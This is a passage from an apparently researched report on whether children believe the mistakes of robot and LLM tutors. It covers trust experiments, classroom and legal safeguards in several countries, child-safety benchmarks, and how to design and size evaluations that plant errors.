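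Researchers have begun to compare the same LLM with and without a robot body, but these comparisons have not tested wrong answers. In *Botson* (2026), people talked to GPT-4o, which newer OpenAI models have since replaced, both as a voice without a body and through a low-cost social robot. They rated which one they trusted more to give correct or useful answers, from 1 (strongly the voice) to 5 (strongly the robot), and the average was exactly 3. They still rated the voice as more helpful, at 4.33 against 2.83 for the robot, partly because it sounded more natural and the conversation flowed better.

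*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) also found that an on-screen body did not increase trust, in this case in LLMs that offered emotional support. Participants rated their trust in the voice-only versions at 7.5 out of 10 on average, and in the versions with a virtual human at 7.05. The gap is small compared with the spread of the ratings, and participants were judging a source of support rather than a teacher.

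There is no good evidence yet on whether a robot's body makes children believe more of its mistakes. The adult results make a large effect less likely, at least when people have no other way to find the answer. Small effects would be hard to detect. If 50% of pupils would believe a certain mistake from a laptop and 60% would believe it from a robot, researchers who tested each pupil on one mistake would need nearly 400 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference.

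### How a body could raise or lower belief

Leyzberg and colleagues point out that people are used to learning from teachers who have bodies, so they may take a physical robot's advice more seriously. The drone experiment slightly supports this. People rated the physical robot as a little more intelligent than the projected one (4.09 against 3.86), and those who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to adopt its answer. But the robot's body had no detectable effect on people's decisions.

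A body could also increase false beliefs without making pupils more trusting, simply by helping them remember more. Suppose a tutor makes 100 statements, 4 of them wrong, and a pupil believes everything she remembers. If she remembers 40% of the statements when the tutor is on a laptop, she will learn 38.4 true things and 1.6 false ones on average. If a robot holds her attention better and she remembers 50%, she will learn 48 true things and 2 false ones, an increase of a quarter in both. A school might reasonably accept that result, but it would gain nothing from a robot whose body only made its mistakes more convincing.

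The robot's presence may also put pressure on pupils. Leyzberg and colleagues mention research in which people did worse on demanding tasks when they felt that someone was present. A girl working out whether an angle is twice or four times another may think less clearly while a robot looks at her and waits. She can close a chat window or leave a message unanswered for five minutes, but ignoring a robot that has just turned to face her is more awkward.

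Other effects of a body could make pupils less likely to believe a robot. The people who talked to the two versions of GPT-4o found the robot less helpful, and a robot that interrupts or pauses for too long may seem less competent than the same model on a screen. Some older children find very human-like robots creepy, but it is unclear whether this makes them doubt what the robots say.

Pupils may be too distracted by a robot to take in what it tells them. In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007) used either an on-screen character or a robot to interview people about their health. As Kennedy and colleagues describe the results, people remembered less of the conversation after talking to a real robot than to a virtual one, perhaps because the robot was so new to them. Kennedy and colleagues also cite a study in which people remembered less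 of a message about healthy eating from a virtual character than from paper. Distraction of this kind would make pupils forget some of a robot's correct answers as well as some of its mistakes.

A robot's movements can also help pupils check what an AI tells them. *RoboBlockly Studio* (2026) describes a system in which learners build programs from blocks with help from an AI assistant. Some learners could run their programs on a physical robot, while others had only the assistant and the screen. Learners with the robot often ran their programs early and used its movements to work out what was wrong. The others relied more on the assistant to confirm that their programs were right, and sometimes left logic errors uncorrected.

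The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because they did not directly compare how well the two groups did on each task or test a richer on-screen simulation. The benefit is also limited to things that a robot can act out. If an assistant wrongly tells a pupil that her program will make the robot turn left, she can watch it turn right. But the robot's movements cannot show her that an assistant is wrong to say Tesla invented the alternating-current system.

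### Whether the effect lasts

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, when the robot was still a novelty. If pupils believe a robot mainly because it is new and impressive, the effect of its body should weaken as they get used to it. They might also learn to ignore its clumsiness, or pay the robot less attention in general. But a robot that answers correctly week after week gives them better reasons to rely on it than they had on the first day.

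The evidence on repeated sessions is sparse. *Responsible Personalisation* describes a study by van Maris and colleagues in which people tended to trust a robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. According to the review, this suggests that a body might make a robot more persuasive over time. But the same study found no significant difference between trust in the robot and trust in its virtual counterpart, so the increase may have come from familiarity or good experience rather than from the body. The study also measured trust only through participants' ratings, so it does not show whether they accepted more wrong answers.

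These experiments have mostly measured children's trust over minutes. Flanagan and colleagues followed it over eight turns of one game, and the comparison of a robot, an adult and a tablet covered only two sessions. González-Oliveras and colleagues kept their circuits experiment short to avoid tiring the students, and they say its longer-term effects remain unexplored. A robot at school could teach the same class for a year. To learn whether its body matters after the first few weeks, researchers would need to compare that class with one that used the same model on laptops for just as long, because pupils may also come to trust a laptop more over time.

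## Safeguards in the classroom and in law

A pupil who believes a robot's mistake may later hear the right answer from her teacher. People who worry about robot tutors assume that this seldom happens, because nothing in the classroom catches the mistake. Schools can take several precautions, each of which would catch only some mistakes. Researchers have rarely tested these precautions separately, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with other aims.

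### Checked answers and teachers who listen

A school can give the model correct answers before the lesson so that it doesn't have to work them out or recall them. This should prevent most wrong sums and false facts on the planned topic. In the LearnLM trial, the model had the correct answers and made very few factual errors, but the trial didn't test the model without them, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

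An answer key cannot stop a model from misstating what a pupil said, as LearnLM sometimes did. It also doesn't help if the software mistakes "fifty" for "fifteen", or if a pupil asks about something outside the prepared material. Even a model that has the right answer may abandon it when a pupil insists on a different one.

A teacher can approve the tutor's replies beforehand, listen to them during the lesson or read a record of them later. Approval worked for typed messages in the LearnLM trial, but a child talking to a robot would have to wait while someone read the robot's next sentence. Approving replies is also tedious, and if mistakes were as rare as LearnLM's, a teacher would approve hundreds of good messages for every bad one and might stop reading closely.

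A teacher can monitor a robot that talks to the whole class more easily than replies on laptops, because the robot says one thing at a time and the teacher can hear all of it. If 24 pupils each get a reply on their own screen every two minutes, the teacher would have to read 12 replies a minute. The teacher loses this advantage if pupils visit the robot in another room, as they did in Sievers' lessons. The teacher also has to recognise the mistake, and someone who doesn't know the history of electricity may not object to the claim about Tesla.

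Having a teacher in the room does not guarantee that anyone is checking what an AI tool tells pupils. New York City is allowing five AI tools in some high school classes this year, all under the "direct supervision of a trained educator", according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). But *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* (New York City Public Schools) describes the tools as support for pupils working independently while the teacher concentrates on a small group. That teacher could stop a pupil from misusing a tool, but would probably not see most of what the tool told the pupil.

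### Telling pupils to check

The dean at Altus Schools reminded pupils to fact-check whatever the robot told them. Checking could catch false dates and outdated facts, which are easy to look up. It is less useful when a robot misreads a pupil's working, because no textbook describes what she did. She also has no reason to check when the robot agrees with her misconception.

The reminder also leaves her to decide what to check. Suppose the robot makes 100 statements, 4 of them wrong, and each takes a minute to look up. Checking them all would take 100 minutes, while checking ten at random would give her only about a one in three chance of finding any of the mistakes. Even the adults who learned statistics from a faulty chatbot, with a textbook to check it against, reported few of its errors. A narrower instruction might work better, such as to look up every name, date and rule before writing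 it in her notes, but none of the four experiments with robot tutors tested this.

Software can do some of the checking. In the workshops where pupils built their own chatbots, Ozturk and colleagues provided a button that sent a reply to a second language model, which reviewed each claim and suggested corrections. A second model may catch an arithmetic error, but it is less likely to catch a popular myth that both models learned from similar text.

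### Answering before the robot does

If a pupil writes down her own answer before the robot speaks, she will notice when the robot's answer differs. Pupils in Hatfield did this, and those with the right answer rejected most of Pepper's wrong ones. The Swedish students also answered first in the circuits experiment, yet they gave up most of their right answers. Answering first is not enough when a pupil cannot check the robot's argument. Neither experiment had a group that heard the robot first, so it isn't clear how much answering first helped, even in Hatfield.

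Writing down a first answer does not help a pupil who makes the same mistake as the robot, and on new material many first answers will be guesses. Still, it takes little time and gives the teacher a record of which pupils replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so she knows what to go over again.

### Lessons on how AI goes wrong

Lessons about AI's mistakes might make pupils more alert to all such mistakes, including those that no teacher hears. The chatbot workshops are one version of these lessons, and they take a fairly large amount of time. Middle school pupils had six hours of sessions over two days, high school pupils had seven and a half hours over six weeks, and second- and third-graders had an hour a day for 13 days. By comparison, most high school students in New York City will get two 45-minute lessons on AI this year.

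Pupils in the workshops also encountered deliberate errors. While they tested their chatbots, a separate model graded the instructions they had written. If the instructions were vague, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be false but just as fluent. Nothing on the screen revealed the rewriting, and pupils could not turn it off.

Middle and high school pupils rated their awareness of AI's false statements higher after the workshops than before. The study had no comparison group, and the survey did not test whether pupils had become better at spotting false statements. Many still wanted their chatbots to sound certain. On a scale from 1 to 3, the final confidence settings averaged 2.68 for the second- and third-graders' chatbots, 2.62 for the middle schoolers' and 2.29 for the high schoolers'. The high schoolers more often made their chatbots disclose their limits. The age groups attended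 different programmes, so age may not explain these differences.

A pupil who gives a chatbot a high confidence setting may still know that sounding sure is different from being right. One middle schooler who understood the difference turned confidence up for a chatbot designed to give wrong answers, but chose a medium setting for a school-subject chatbot so that it would accept correction. Other pupils used standards that had little to do with accuracy, such as whether a chatbot did what they had built it to do. One teacher described younger children who said they could not trust a chatbot character from a shared story because he had eaten an entire picnic. Social trust of this kind would not help them judge whether the character was right about fractions.

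Older pupils reasoned more about how a chatbot handles mistakes, but their solutions could cause new mistakes. A high schooler found that a chatbot set to high confidence and assertiveness kept defending a false statement, while one set to medium conceded when told it was wrong. A chatbot that concedes so easily may also concede to a pupil who is wrong.

The planted errors may even have wrongly taught some pupils that good instructions make a chatbot accurate. One middle schooler reported that the chatbot improved after it was given a new rule to always double-check its information. But the system stopped planting errors once a pupil's instructions were clear and specific enough, so the rule may have worked only because it met that standard. An ordinary chatbot can make mistakes however well a pupil writes its instructions, and a pupil who believes otherwise could end up trusting it too much.

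Ozturk and colleagues cite work by Druga and Ko (2021) in which children who trained their own machine learning models became more sceptical of what devices could do. But scepticism can make pupils reject useful corrections, so lessons on AI's mistakes help only if pupils get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Children who taught a robot

A robot can also play the learner, so that the child has to correct its mistakes and might learn from them. *Teaching social robots* (2025) tested this at the University of Waterloo in Canada with 114 children aged 8 to 11. Each child taught a NAO robot called Beta where aliens live in a made-up system of planets, countries, provinces and cities. The child asked Beta about 20 pictures of aliens, one at a time, and could check every reply against an answer key. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, following a script.

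One version of Beta made no mistakes. Another made the mistakes a learner normally makes, getting the first question at each level of the system wrong and the second right. The third did the opposite, getting new material right and then making mistakes on what the child had already taught it. The last two versions made the same number of mistakes. Afterwards, the researchers took away the key and asked the children to place eight aliens themselves.

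| Beta's mistakes | Acts of teaching per opportunity | Aliens the child placed correctly | How much the child thought Beta had learned (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | 4.43 of 8 | 3.80 |
| On new material | 1.78 | 4.69 of 8 | 3.92 |
| On material already taught | 1.72 | 5.87 of 8 | 3.43 |

Children did more teaching, such as checking the key, saying yes or no, or explaining a rule, with both robots that made mistakes. But only the odd pattern of mistakes clearly improved the children's own scores. Ordinary mistakes produced a difference of about a quarter of a card, which could easily be due to chance. The amount of teaching did not explain the odd robot's advantage. The researchers suspect that its strange behaviour surprised children into paying closer attention, but they did not measure attention.

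This experiment therefore only partly supports the view that errors help learning. The benefit came from one pattern of mistakes, in a single session, with fewer than 40 children in each group. The children who learned most were also poor judges of how much they had learned, as children's ratings of their own learning reliably tracked their scores only when Beta made no mistakes. The test counted only correct placements, so it does not show whether any children learned Beta's wrong answers.

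It is also weak evidence about a tutor's mistakes, because these children had the right answers in front of them and knew that Beta was the learner, so they could treat each mistake as something to fix. A pupil whose tutor tells her that shorter decimals are always larger has no answer key and no reason to look for one. She takes the statement as something to remember, though it would be a useful exercise if she were correcting a learner.

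A tutor can make its errors more like Beta's by announcing them. In *It's LeviOsa, Not LevioSA*, a robot read a book to children aged six to eight, who had been told to point out and correct any mistakes. A teacher could tell a class that the robot will say three false things about volcanoes. But if the robot adds a fourth by accident, pupils who have found the three may assume that everything else is true.

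Giving the robot a learner's role has practical limits too. Someone other than the robot has to supply the child with correct material. Children also have to believe the role, but most of the Tanzanian pupils who met the robot presented as a ten-year-old still thought of it as a tutor.

### New York's bill and the two city restrictions

Lawmakers and school districts have mostly dealt with robots and chatbots by restricting who may use them. On 2 September 2026, about six weeks after Salamanca put its robot on hold, bill A11693 went to the New York State Assembly's education committee. The bill, *Humanoid robots and artificial intelligence avatars in instructional settings* (2026), would require every school district and charter school to adopt a written policy barring humanoid robots from teaching, tutoring or grading pupils.

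The bill defines a humanoid robot broadly, as any physical device that uses AI to respond to people and that its maker designed or marketed to simulate human appearance, expression, movement, voice or social interaction. A talking machine with no arms or face could qualify. On-screen avatars appear in the bill's titles but in none of its provisions. Salamanca therefore could not have used Sally as a tutor, but could still have offered pupils her avatar on their laptops. Treating the two differently makes sense as protection against mistakes only if the physical robot misleads pupils more than the avatar would, and there is no good evidence of that. The bill does not require anyone to measure what pupils believe.

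New York City's restriction, announced the same day, covers screens as well. For the 2026–27 school year, nearly 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade may not use software with student-facing generative AI, with exceptions such as assistive technology for pupils with disabilities. A robot tutor that runs on an LLM would fall under this rule. In high schools, up to 50,000 students can take part in trials of the five approved tools, none of which is a robot.

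The city has promised to study the results. A coalition of students, parents, teachers and experts will report in April 2027. The school system is working on a "limited evaluation plan" for the trials but has not committed to measuring whether students believe wrong answers. It currently reviews new software only for privacy and security, but plans to add instructional effectiveness.

Los Angeles went further and restricted generative AI for students of all ages. Until September, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the district now blocks AI websites and apps on the laptops and tablets it issues, which affects an estimated 378,000 students. The block alone would not stop a robot with its own internet connection, though the wider restriction presumably would.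 District software can record to the second how long a student spends in an app, but the policy as reported does not require anyone to check whether the student believed false information in it. A committee will recommend longer-term rules by the end of the school year.

### Rules in England, the European Union and China

England has the most detailed standards for how an AI tutor should behave. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out the standards suppliers should meet for a product to count as safe in schools and colleges. Several of them bear on mistakes. A product should ask a learner to attempt a first step or explain her thinking before it gives an answer, and should show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should not flatter her, press her to conform or express unjustified confidence. It should also keep a record of what learners ask and what it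 replies, which would let a teacher review a lesson. Altus erases its robot's memory after every interaction, so its teachers may not be able to do this.

The standards also discourage names, avatars and characters that give an impression of personhood, except in short, clearly marked role-play. A robot could perhaps play Tesla for ten minutes, but a humanoid with its own name and personality would be hard to reconcile with them. This restriction might do less to prevent overtrust than the rule about unjustified confidence, since children's trust seems to depend more on what they believe a robot knows than on whether they believe it has feelings.

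Suppliers have to monitor how pupils use their products, but not whether pupils form false beliefs. Products should report how long each learner uses them, how emotionally involved she becomes and how often she hands her thinking over to the system, for example by pasting in an answer. A pupil who solves a problem correctly on her own and then gives up her answer because the tutor disagrees would show none of the warning signs on the department's list. The closest requirement is that suppliers should publish a plan for assessing the product's effect on children's development, including the outcomes they will measure. Those outcomes could include false beliefs that pupils retain, but they don't have to.

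The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems according to how they are used. It classes as high-risk any system intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a pupil's learning. A robot that marks answers and chooses the next exercise would probably qualify, while one that only explains a topic might not. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, state how accurate the system is and make human oversight possible. The Act mentions the risk that human overseers will rely on a system too much, but it does not require anyone to measure whether pupils believe a system's mistakes. The duties on suppliers were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

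The Act also prohibits using AI in schools to infer emotions from people's faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. This may be why Vita Boy, the robot that visited a school in Monza, is not supposed to work out whether a child is sad. The prohibition protects pupils' privacy and dignity, but it does not address the accuracy of a robot's statements about history.

China promotes AI in schools but limits younger pupils' access to it. The Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) prohibits primary pupils from using open-ended content generation by themselves and prohibits teachers from substituting AI for their core teaching (People's Daily, *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools*, 2025). Middle school pupils may explore AI-generated content, according to China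 Daily (2026). In April 2026 the ministry and four other government bodies published an *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) that encourages many more uses. The published accounts of these documents mention no requirement to test whether pupils believe an AI's mistakes.

China's separate rules on human-like AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), took effect in July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Educational services without such interaction are exempt, so the rules would not cover a robot that only taught mathematics, however human it looked. They might cover a robot that also acted as a companion or wellness coach, which would then need parental consent for children under 14. Providers must assess safety measures,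 training data, how they handle users in crisis, and complaints, among other things, but they are not required to assess whether users believe false statements.

### A ban or supervised trials

Supporters of a ban argue that schools should not expose children to a technology before anyone has shown that it helps them. In April 2026 a coalition of more than 250 doctors, child development experts and advocacy groups called for a five-year moratorium on generative AI in schools, mainly because they worried that children would not learn how to learn, according to Fortune (2026). The risk of mistakes is also a reasonable argument for a ban. If neither the pupil nor the teacher recognises a mistake, nobody complains, so a school could use a robot for years without knowing what false beliefs it had taught. If the robot's benefits are equally uncertain, pupils may lose little by waiting a year.

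Opponents say that a ban would deprive some pupils of useful help. In Axios's *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, says that technology has many benefits for students with special needs and those learning English. However, New York City exempts both groups from parts of its policy. Bans on software are also hard to enforce, much harder than a ban on six-foot robots, because companies have built AI into ordinary products. For instance, Google's Gemini can appear when a student searches on a school Chromebook.

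The Los Angeles school district cannot stop students from using AI for schoolwork on their own phones and computers unless they sign in with a district account. When a chatbot makes a mistake at home, the pupil has no teacher or classmates there to object. A school ban prevents AI mistakes in lessons, but it may move some of the use to the home, where there are fewer safeguards.

A ban also limits what schools can learn. New York City's trials involve only high school students, so when the coalition reports in April, it will have no results from the city's classrooms on the younger pupils the moratorium covers. Supervised trials can be fairly safe, as the LearnLM trial seems to have been, but having a person check every message removes the mistakes whose effects researchers need to understand. To study those effects, a trial would have to let pupils respond to a few chosen mistakes before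 a teacher corrected the errors, as the researchers did in Tanzania.

The New York bill has no exception for research. If it became law, schools in the state could not take part in a trial that compared a robot tutor with the same AI on a laptop, even with a teacher present throughout. An exemption for short, supervised trials with parents' consent would allow researchers to test whether robots mislead children more than screens do, while still keeping them out of everyday teaching.

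## What an evaluation of a robot tutor should measure

Schools and researchers mostly judge robots by how much pupils learn, how engaged they are and how much they like the robot. Stower and Calvo-Barajas note that learning is the main outcome in much research on robots and typically developing children. *Social robots* (De Winter, Dodou and colleagues, 2026) pools results on learning in a meta-analysis. Altus also asks pupils for three words to describe its robot, according to Voice of San Diego. A pupil could do well on all of these measures and still believe several of the robot's mistakes.

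A test detects a false belief only if one of its questions is about that belief. Suppose a robot teaches a class 30 facts about electricity, one of them wrong, and the test covers ten of the right ones. The class could average 90% without the teacher knowing how many pupils believed the wrong one. The test that Rutatola and colleagues gave their Tanzanian pupils after the session left out the easy sums on which the robot had argued for wrong answers, so it couldn't show whether pupils believed those answers. Measuring engagement is even less informative, since an attentive pupil takes in more of the robot's mistakes as well as more of its correct statements.

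### Benchmarks and trust scales made for children

Developers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with rules for scoring the replies. Several benchmarks now concern children, and most test whether a model keeps a child safe. *CAREBench* (2026) has 500 prompts on risks such as grooming, deception and emotional dependence. *MinorBench* tests whether models refuse unsafe requests from children. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) tests models' safety separately for ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, and *SproutBench* (2025) covers 20 types of child safety. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still teach a child something false, such as that shorter decimals are always larger.

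*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tests something closer to ordinary questions and answers. Its benchmark, KIDBench, has 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask. A second language model scores each reply from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as safe content, suitable language and a supportive tone. Accuracy has no separate score, though the judging model can tag a reply as factually inaccurate. When the researchers reworded the questions to make clear that a child was asking, every model's average score rose, but so did the share of replies tagged as inaccurate, from 3.4% to 7.6%. A model can therefore score higher while making more mistakes.

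KORA, a project that tests AI for child safety, includes false information and agreement with a child's misconceptions among its 26 risks. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports a score of 26% for educational integrity, but that category also covers help with cheating and explanations that don't suit the child's age, so the score is not an error rate. In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, 47% of 1,144 conversations with 11 apps failed. An AI played the child in every conversation, which KORA lists as a limitation. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* also describes testers who simulate young users. Such simulations can show what a tutor tells children, but not what children then believe.

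Trust questionnaires given to children tend to ask about trust in general. Van Straten, Kühne and colleagues (2020) developed a four-item trust scale with 87 Dutch children aged 7 to 11 who had met a NAO robot (*Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation*). They defined trust as the belief that someone is benevolent and honest. This is social trust, and an honest robot can still be wrong. The questionnaire in *Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!* asked children whether they would trust the robot's advice and whether they would tell it their secrets.

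K-AI Trust, a newer scale, is for children who have just used an AI system. Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026), in *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, began with a sample of 289 children and checked the scale's structure with 85 of them. Its questions cover how competent and fair the system seems, whether the child understands and can control it, and how comfortable she feels with it. They treat these as parts of one kind of trust, so a pupil who finds a tutor pleasant but often wrong could get the same total as one who finds it dull but reliable.

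Many studies don't use a scale designed for children. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) measured Chinese middle school pupils' trust with a general 12-item scale of trust in computers. In the studies that *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) reviews, researchers wrote their own questions about trust in 26.5% of cases and used validated tools in 20.6%.

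Asking children directly about a tutor's accuracy helps only a little. In December 2025, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler had 23 German pupils aged 9 to 13 work with a talking tutor in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks (*Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, 2026). The tutor, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could hear the pupils and see their screens. A video had warned them that it could be wrong. Afterwards, nine said they trusted its answers to be always correct. Only seven said they had noticed it making mistakes or talking nonsense, although every pupil had heard at least one wrong or misleading reply. The questionnaire does not show which mistakes the pupils believed.

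### Six measures

To find out whether pupils believe a robot tutor's mistakes, and whether those beliefs last, researchers would need to record six things:

1. How often the tutor makes each type of mistake in real lessons.
2. What each pupil already knows about the material.
3. How often pupils make a correct-to-wrong switch, replacing a right answer with the tutor's wrong one.
4. How often pupils accept the tutor's right answers.
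5. Whether pupils give the same answers in private as they do in front of the tutor.
6. Which false beliefs pupils retain at a later test without the tutor.

To count the tutor's mistakes, people have to read transcripts of its lessons and sort the mistakes by type. Liu and colleagues define two types that fact-checking alone could miss. In a "missed error", the tutor overlooks a pupil's mistake or approves a wrong answer, for example by praising a pupil who writes that 7 × 8 = 54. In a "false error", it marks a right answer as wrong.

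Where researchers count a tutor's mistakes matters as much as how they define them. Before taking their Scratch tutor into class, Jacobs and colleagues tested it in a quiet room. An adult put 24 typical pupil errors into Scratch programs, one at a time, and described each to the tutor through a studio microphone.

| Tutor's mistake | Adult tester in a quiet room | Pupils in class |
|---|---|---|
| Central factual error | 19 of 124 replies (15%) | 199 of 1,170 (17%) |
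| Incorrect instruction | 9 of 124 (7%) | 231 of 1,170 (20%) |
| Missed an existing error | 8 of 51 replies about errors (16%) | 371 of 603 (62%) |
| Found an error that did not exist | 6 of 124 (5%) | 48 of 1,170 (4%) |

The trial run predicted the rate of factual errors fairly well but greatly underestimated how often the tutor would miss pupils' errors. Pupils spoke in short phrases, with a median of six words, and their most common reply was "yes". In one exchange, the tutor took a pupil's "yes" as confirmation that her blocks were in the right place, although the screen showed they were not. Google had also updated the model between the trial run and the lessons, so the way pupils spoke may not explain the whole difference. The percentages also count replies, and several replies could concern the same uncorrected error. Even so, a school should not rely on an error rate from an adult's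 trial run in an office.

Researchers can give pupils a written test about a week before the lessons. Pupils should write their answers rather than choose from two options, and say how sure they are, so that a lucky guess does not count as knowledge. The test may make pupils more alert to the tutor's mistakes on the points it covers. To check for this, researchers can leave some points out of the first test and include them only in the last one.

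To count correct-to-wrong switches, the program has to store the pupil's answer before the tutor speaks and her final answer afterwards, as Rutatola and colleagues' program did. The same records show when a pupil replaces a wrong answer with the tutor's right one. Researchers need both counts because a pupil who ignores the tutor makes no correct-to-wrong switches but also learns nothing from the tutor. When the material is new, pupils have no right answer to give up, so researchers can only compare how often they accept the tutor's true and false statements.

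Public answers are easy to collect, since the pupil tells the robot what she thinks. For a private answer, she could write on a sheet that only the researcher will read, after the robot has left the room. A child who has just agreed with the robot aloud may write the same thing to be consistent, so it would be better to collect public answers on some questions and private answers on others, and to swap the two sets of questions for half the pupils.

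A teacher or researcher should give the delayed test days or weeks later, with no tutor in the room. The test should also ask pupils to use what they learned, because a pupil may forget the wording of a false rule but still apply it.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

If pupils reject most of a tutor's mistakes, they may be good at recognising mistakes or may just reject a lot of what it says. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection, a method that compares how people respond when something is there and when it is not. Here the thing to detect is a wrong answer. Let *H* be the share of wrong answers that pupils reject and *F* the share of right answers that they reject. Their ability to tell the two apart, called *d*′ ("d prime"), is:

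*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A pupil who rejects right answers as often as wrong ones has a *d*′ of 0, no matter how many mistakes the pupil catches.

In the Hatfield experiment by Helal and colleagues, pupils rejected 332 of the robot's 460 wrong answers (72.2%) and 130 of its 781 right ones (16.6%). These percentages convert to z-scores of 0.59 and −0.97, and the difference between them gives a *d*′ of about 1.6. In the standard model, someone with this *d*′ who saw a right answer and a wrong one side by side would pick out the wrong one about 86% of the time. The calculation counts "undecided" ratings as not rejecting the answer, and leaving them out raises *d*′ to about 1.9.

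| Ratings in Hatfield | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pupils | 332 of 460 (72%) | 130 of 781 (17%) | 1.6 |
| Pupil's own answer was right | 176 of 217 (81%) | 22 of 533 (4%) | 2.6 |
| Pupil's own answer was wrong | 156 of 243 (64%) | 108 of 248 (44%) | 0.5 |

The overall figure therefore combines pupils who could tell very well when the robot was wrong with pupils who could barely tell at all.

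Two groups can also be similarly good at spotting mistakes but look different because one rejects more answers overall. When the Swedish students disagreed with the robot about electric circuits, they resisted 24% of its wrong answers and 12% of its right ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.5. The Hatfield children whose own answers were wrong had about the same *d*′, but they rejected 64% of the robot's wrong answers because they rejected far more answers of both kinds. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured rejection differently, but the Hatfield children were not necessarily any better at spotting a mistake.

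These scores combine the ratings of many pupils, so they do not describe any particular child. If the tutor makes only a few mistakes, a single pupil's score is very unreliable, and the formula breaks down if she rejects all of them or none. To score individual pupils in that case, researchers would need a statistical model that estimates all the pupils' scores together. The method also requires each statement to be clearly right or wrong, so it leaves out the 297 ratings of Pepper's partly wrong replies. An evaluation could include such replies by asking pupils to rate the answer and the explanation separately.

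### The same words from a robot, a screen and a page

To test whether a robot's body matters, researchers could have one LLM write a course of lessons and use the same words in three groups. Researchers would randomly assign pupils to hear the lessons from a robot in the room, hear them from a video of the same robot on a laptop, or read them as text. All pupils would answer on identical tablets. The program should let pupils reread the text and should record when they do.

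Most of the tutor's statements should be right, because pupils who hear mistakes constantly soon become suspicious. The Scratch tutor gave about 51 replies about the task per lesson. If one reply in 100 contained a planted error, a pupil would hear roughly four errors over eight lessons. An evaluation with errors this rare therefore needs repeated sessions, which also give the robot's novelty time to wear off. Researchers could then compare how readily pupils accept a mistake in the first week and in the fourth.

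The planted errors should include the kinds real tutors make, such as a wrong sum, a right answer explained with a false rule, a misreading of the pupil's work, agreement with a common misconception, and a false claim about something new to the pupil. To plant misreadings, the researchers would have to prepare different replies for different pupil answers and check every reply for unintended mistakes.

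For each planted error, half the pupils should hear the correct version of the same statement. Pupils already have misconceptions of their own, so some will give the wrong answer at the delayed test whatever the tutor says. If 30% of those who heard the mistake give the wrong answer, and 12% of those who heard the correct version do, the mistake accounts for about 18 of those 30 percentage points. With eight such statements, each pupil could hear four wrong and four right, so every group would hear the same number of mistakes.

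Testing pupils aged about 7, 11 and 15 would cover much more of school life than existing experiments on selective trust, which mostly involve children aged seven and under. Each age group would need its own material, since a sum that a 15-year-old finds obvious may be new to a seven-year-old. For each group, the researchers should choose statements that about the same share of pupils already know. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might only mean that the material was harder for one of them.

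### How many pupils it would take

In Tanzania, pupils gave up right answers for the robot's wrong ones in 12% of cases. Suppose that pupils do so 12% of the time with a laptop and 20% of the time with a robot. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the researchers need this many pupils in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.12 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.80] / (0.20 − 0.12)² ≈ 325

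This calculation assumes that each pupil gives one answer and that no pupil's answer affects another's. With groups of 27, as in Tanzania, a study would have about one chance in eight of detecting the same difference. Three groups of 325 make 975 pupils, and testing three ages separately would require nearly 3,000. Only pupils who start with the right answer can switch to a wrong one, so if 60% of them start right, each group needs about 540.

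Assigning whole classes to the same tutor raises the required sample size further, because pupils in a class share a teacher and hear one another's objections, so their answers tend to be alike. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of pupils in a class and *ρ* is how alike their answers are, from 0 to 1. If classes have 25 pupils and *ρ* is 0.1, the multiplier is 3.4, and each group needs about 1,100 pupils. Giving different tutors to pupils in the same class would avoid most of this increase, but the pupils might compare answers.

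Testing each pupil on several errors reduces the number of pupils needed, but only to a limited extent, because some pupils are much more likely than others to give way. In Tanzania, 13 of the 54 pupils made all 26 switches. Judging by how those switches were spread, testing a pupil on four errors provides about as much information as two independent answers. Each group would then need about 170 pupils instead of 325, before adjusting for the grouping of pupils into classes.

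Retained false beliefs are rarer than switches, so studying them takes more pupils. If half the switches lasted until the delayed test, the study would compare rates of 6% and 10%, which would require about 720 pupils per group if each gave one answer. Stower and Calvo-Barajas advise researchers on children and robots to simplify their designs and calculate the necessary sample size in advance. Here, that probably means starting with one age group and two versions of the tutor, the robot and the laptop.

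### Estimating the harm

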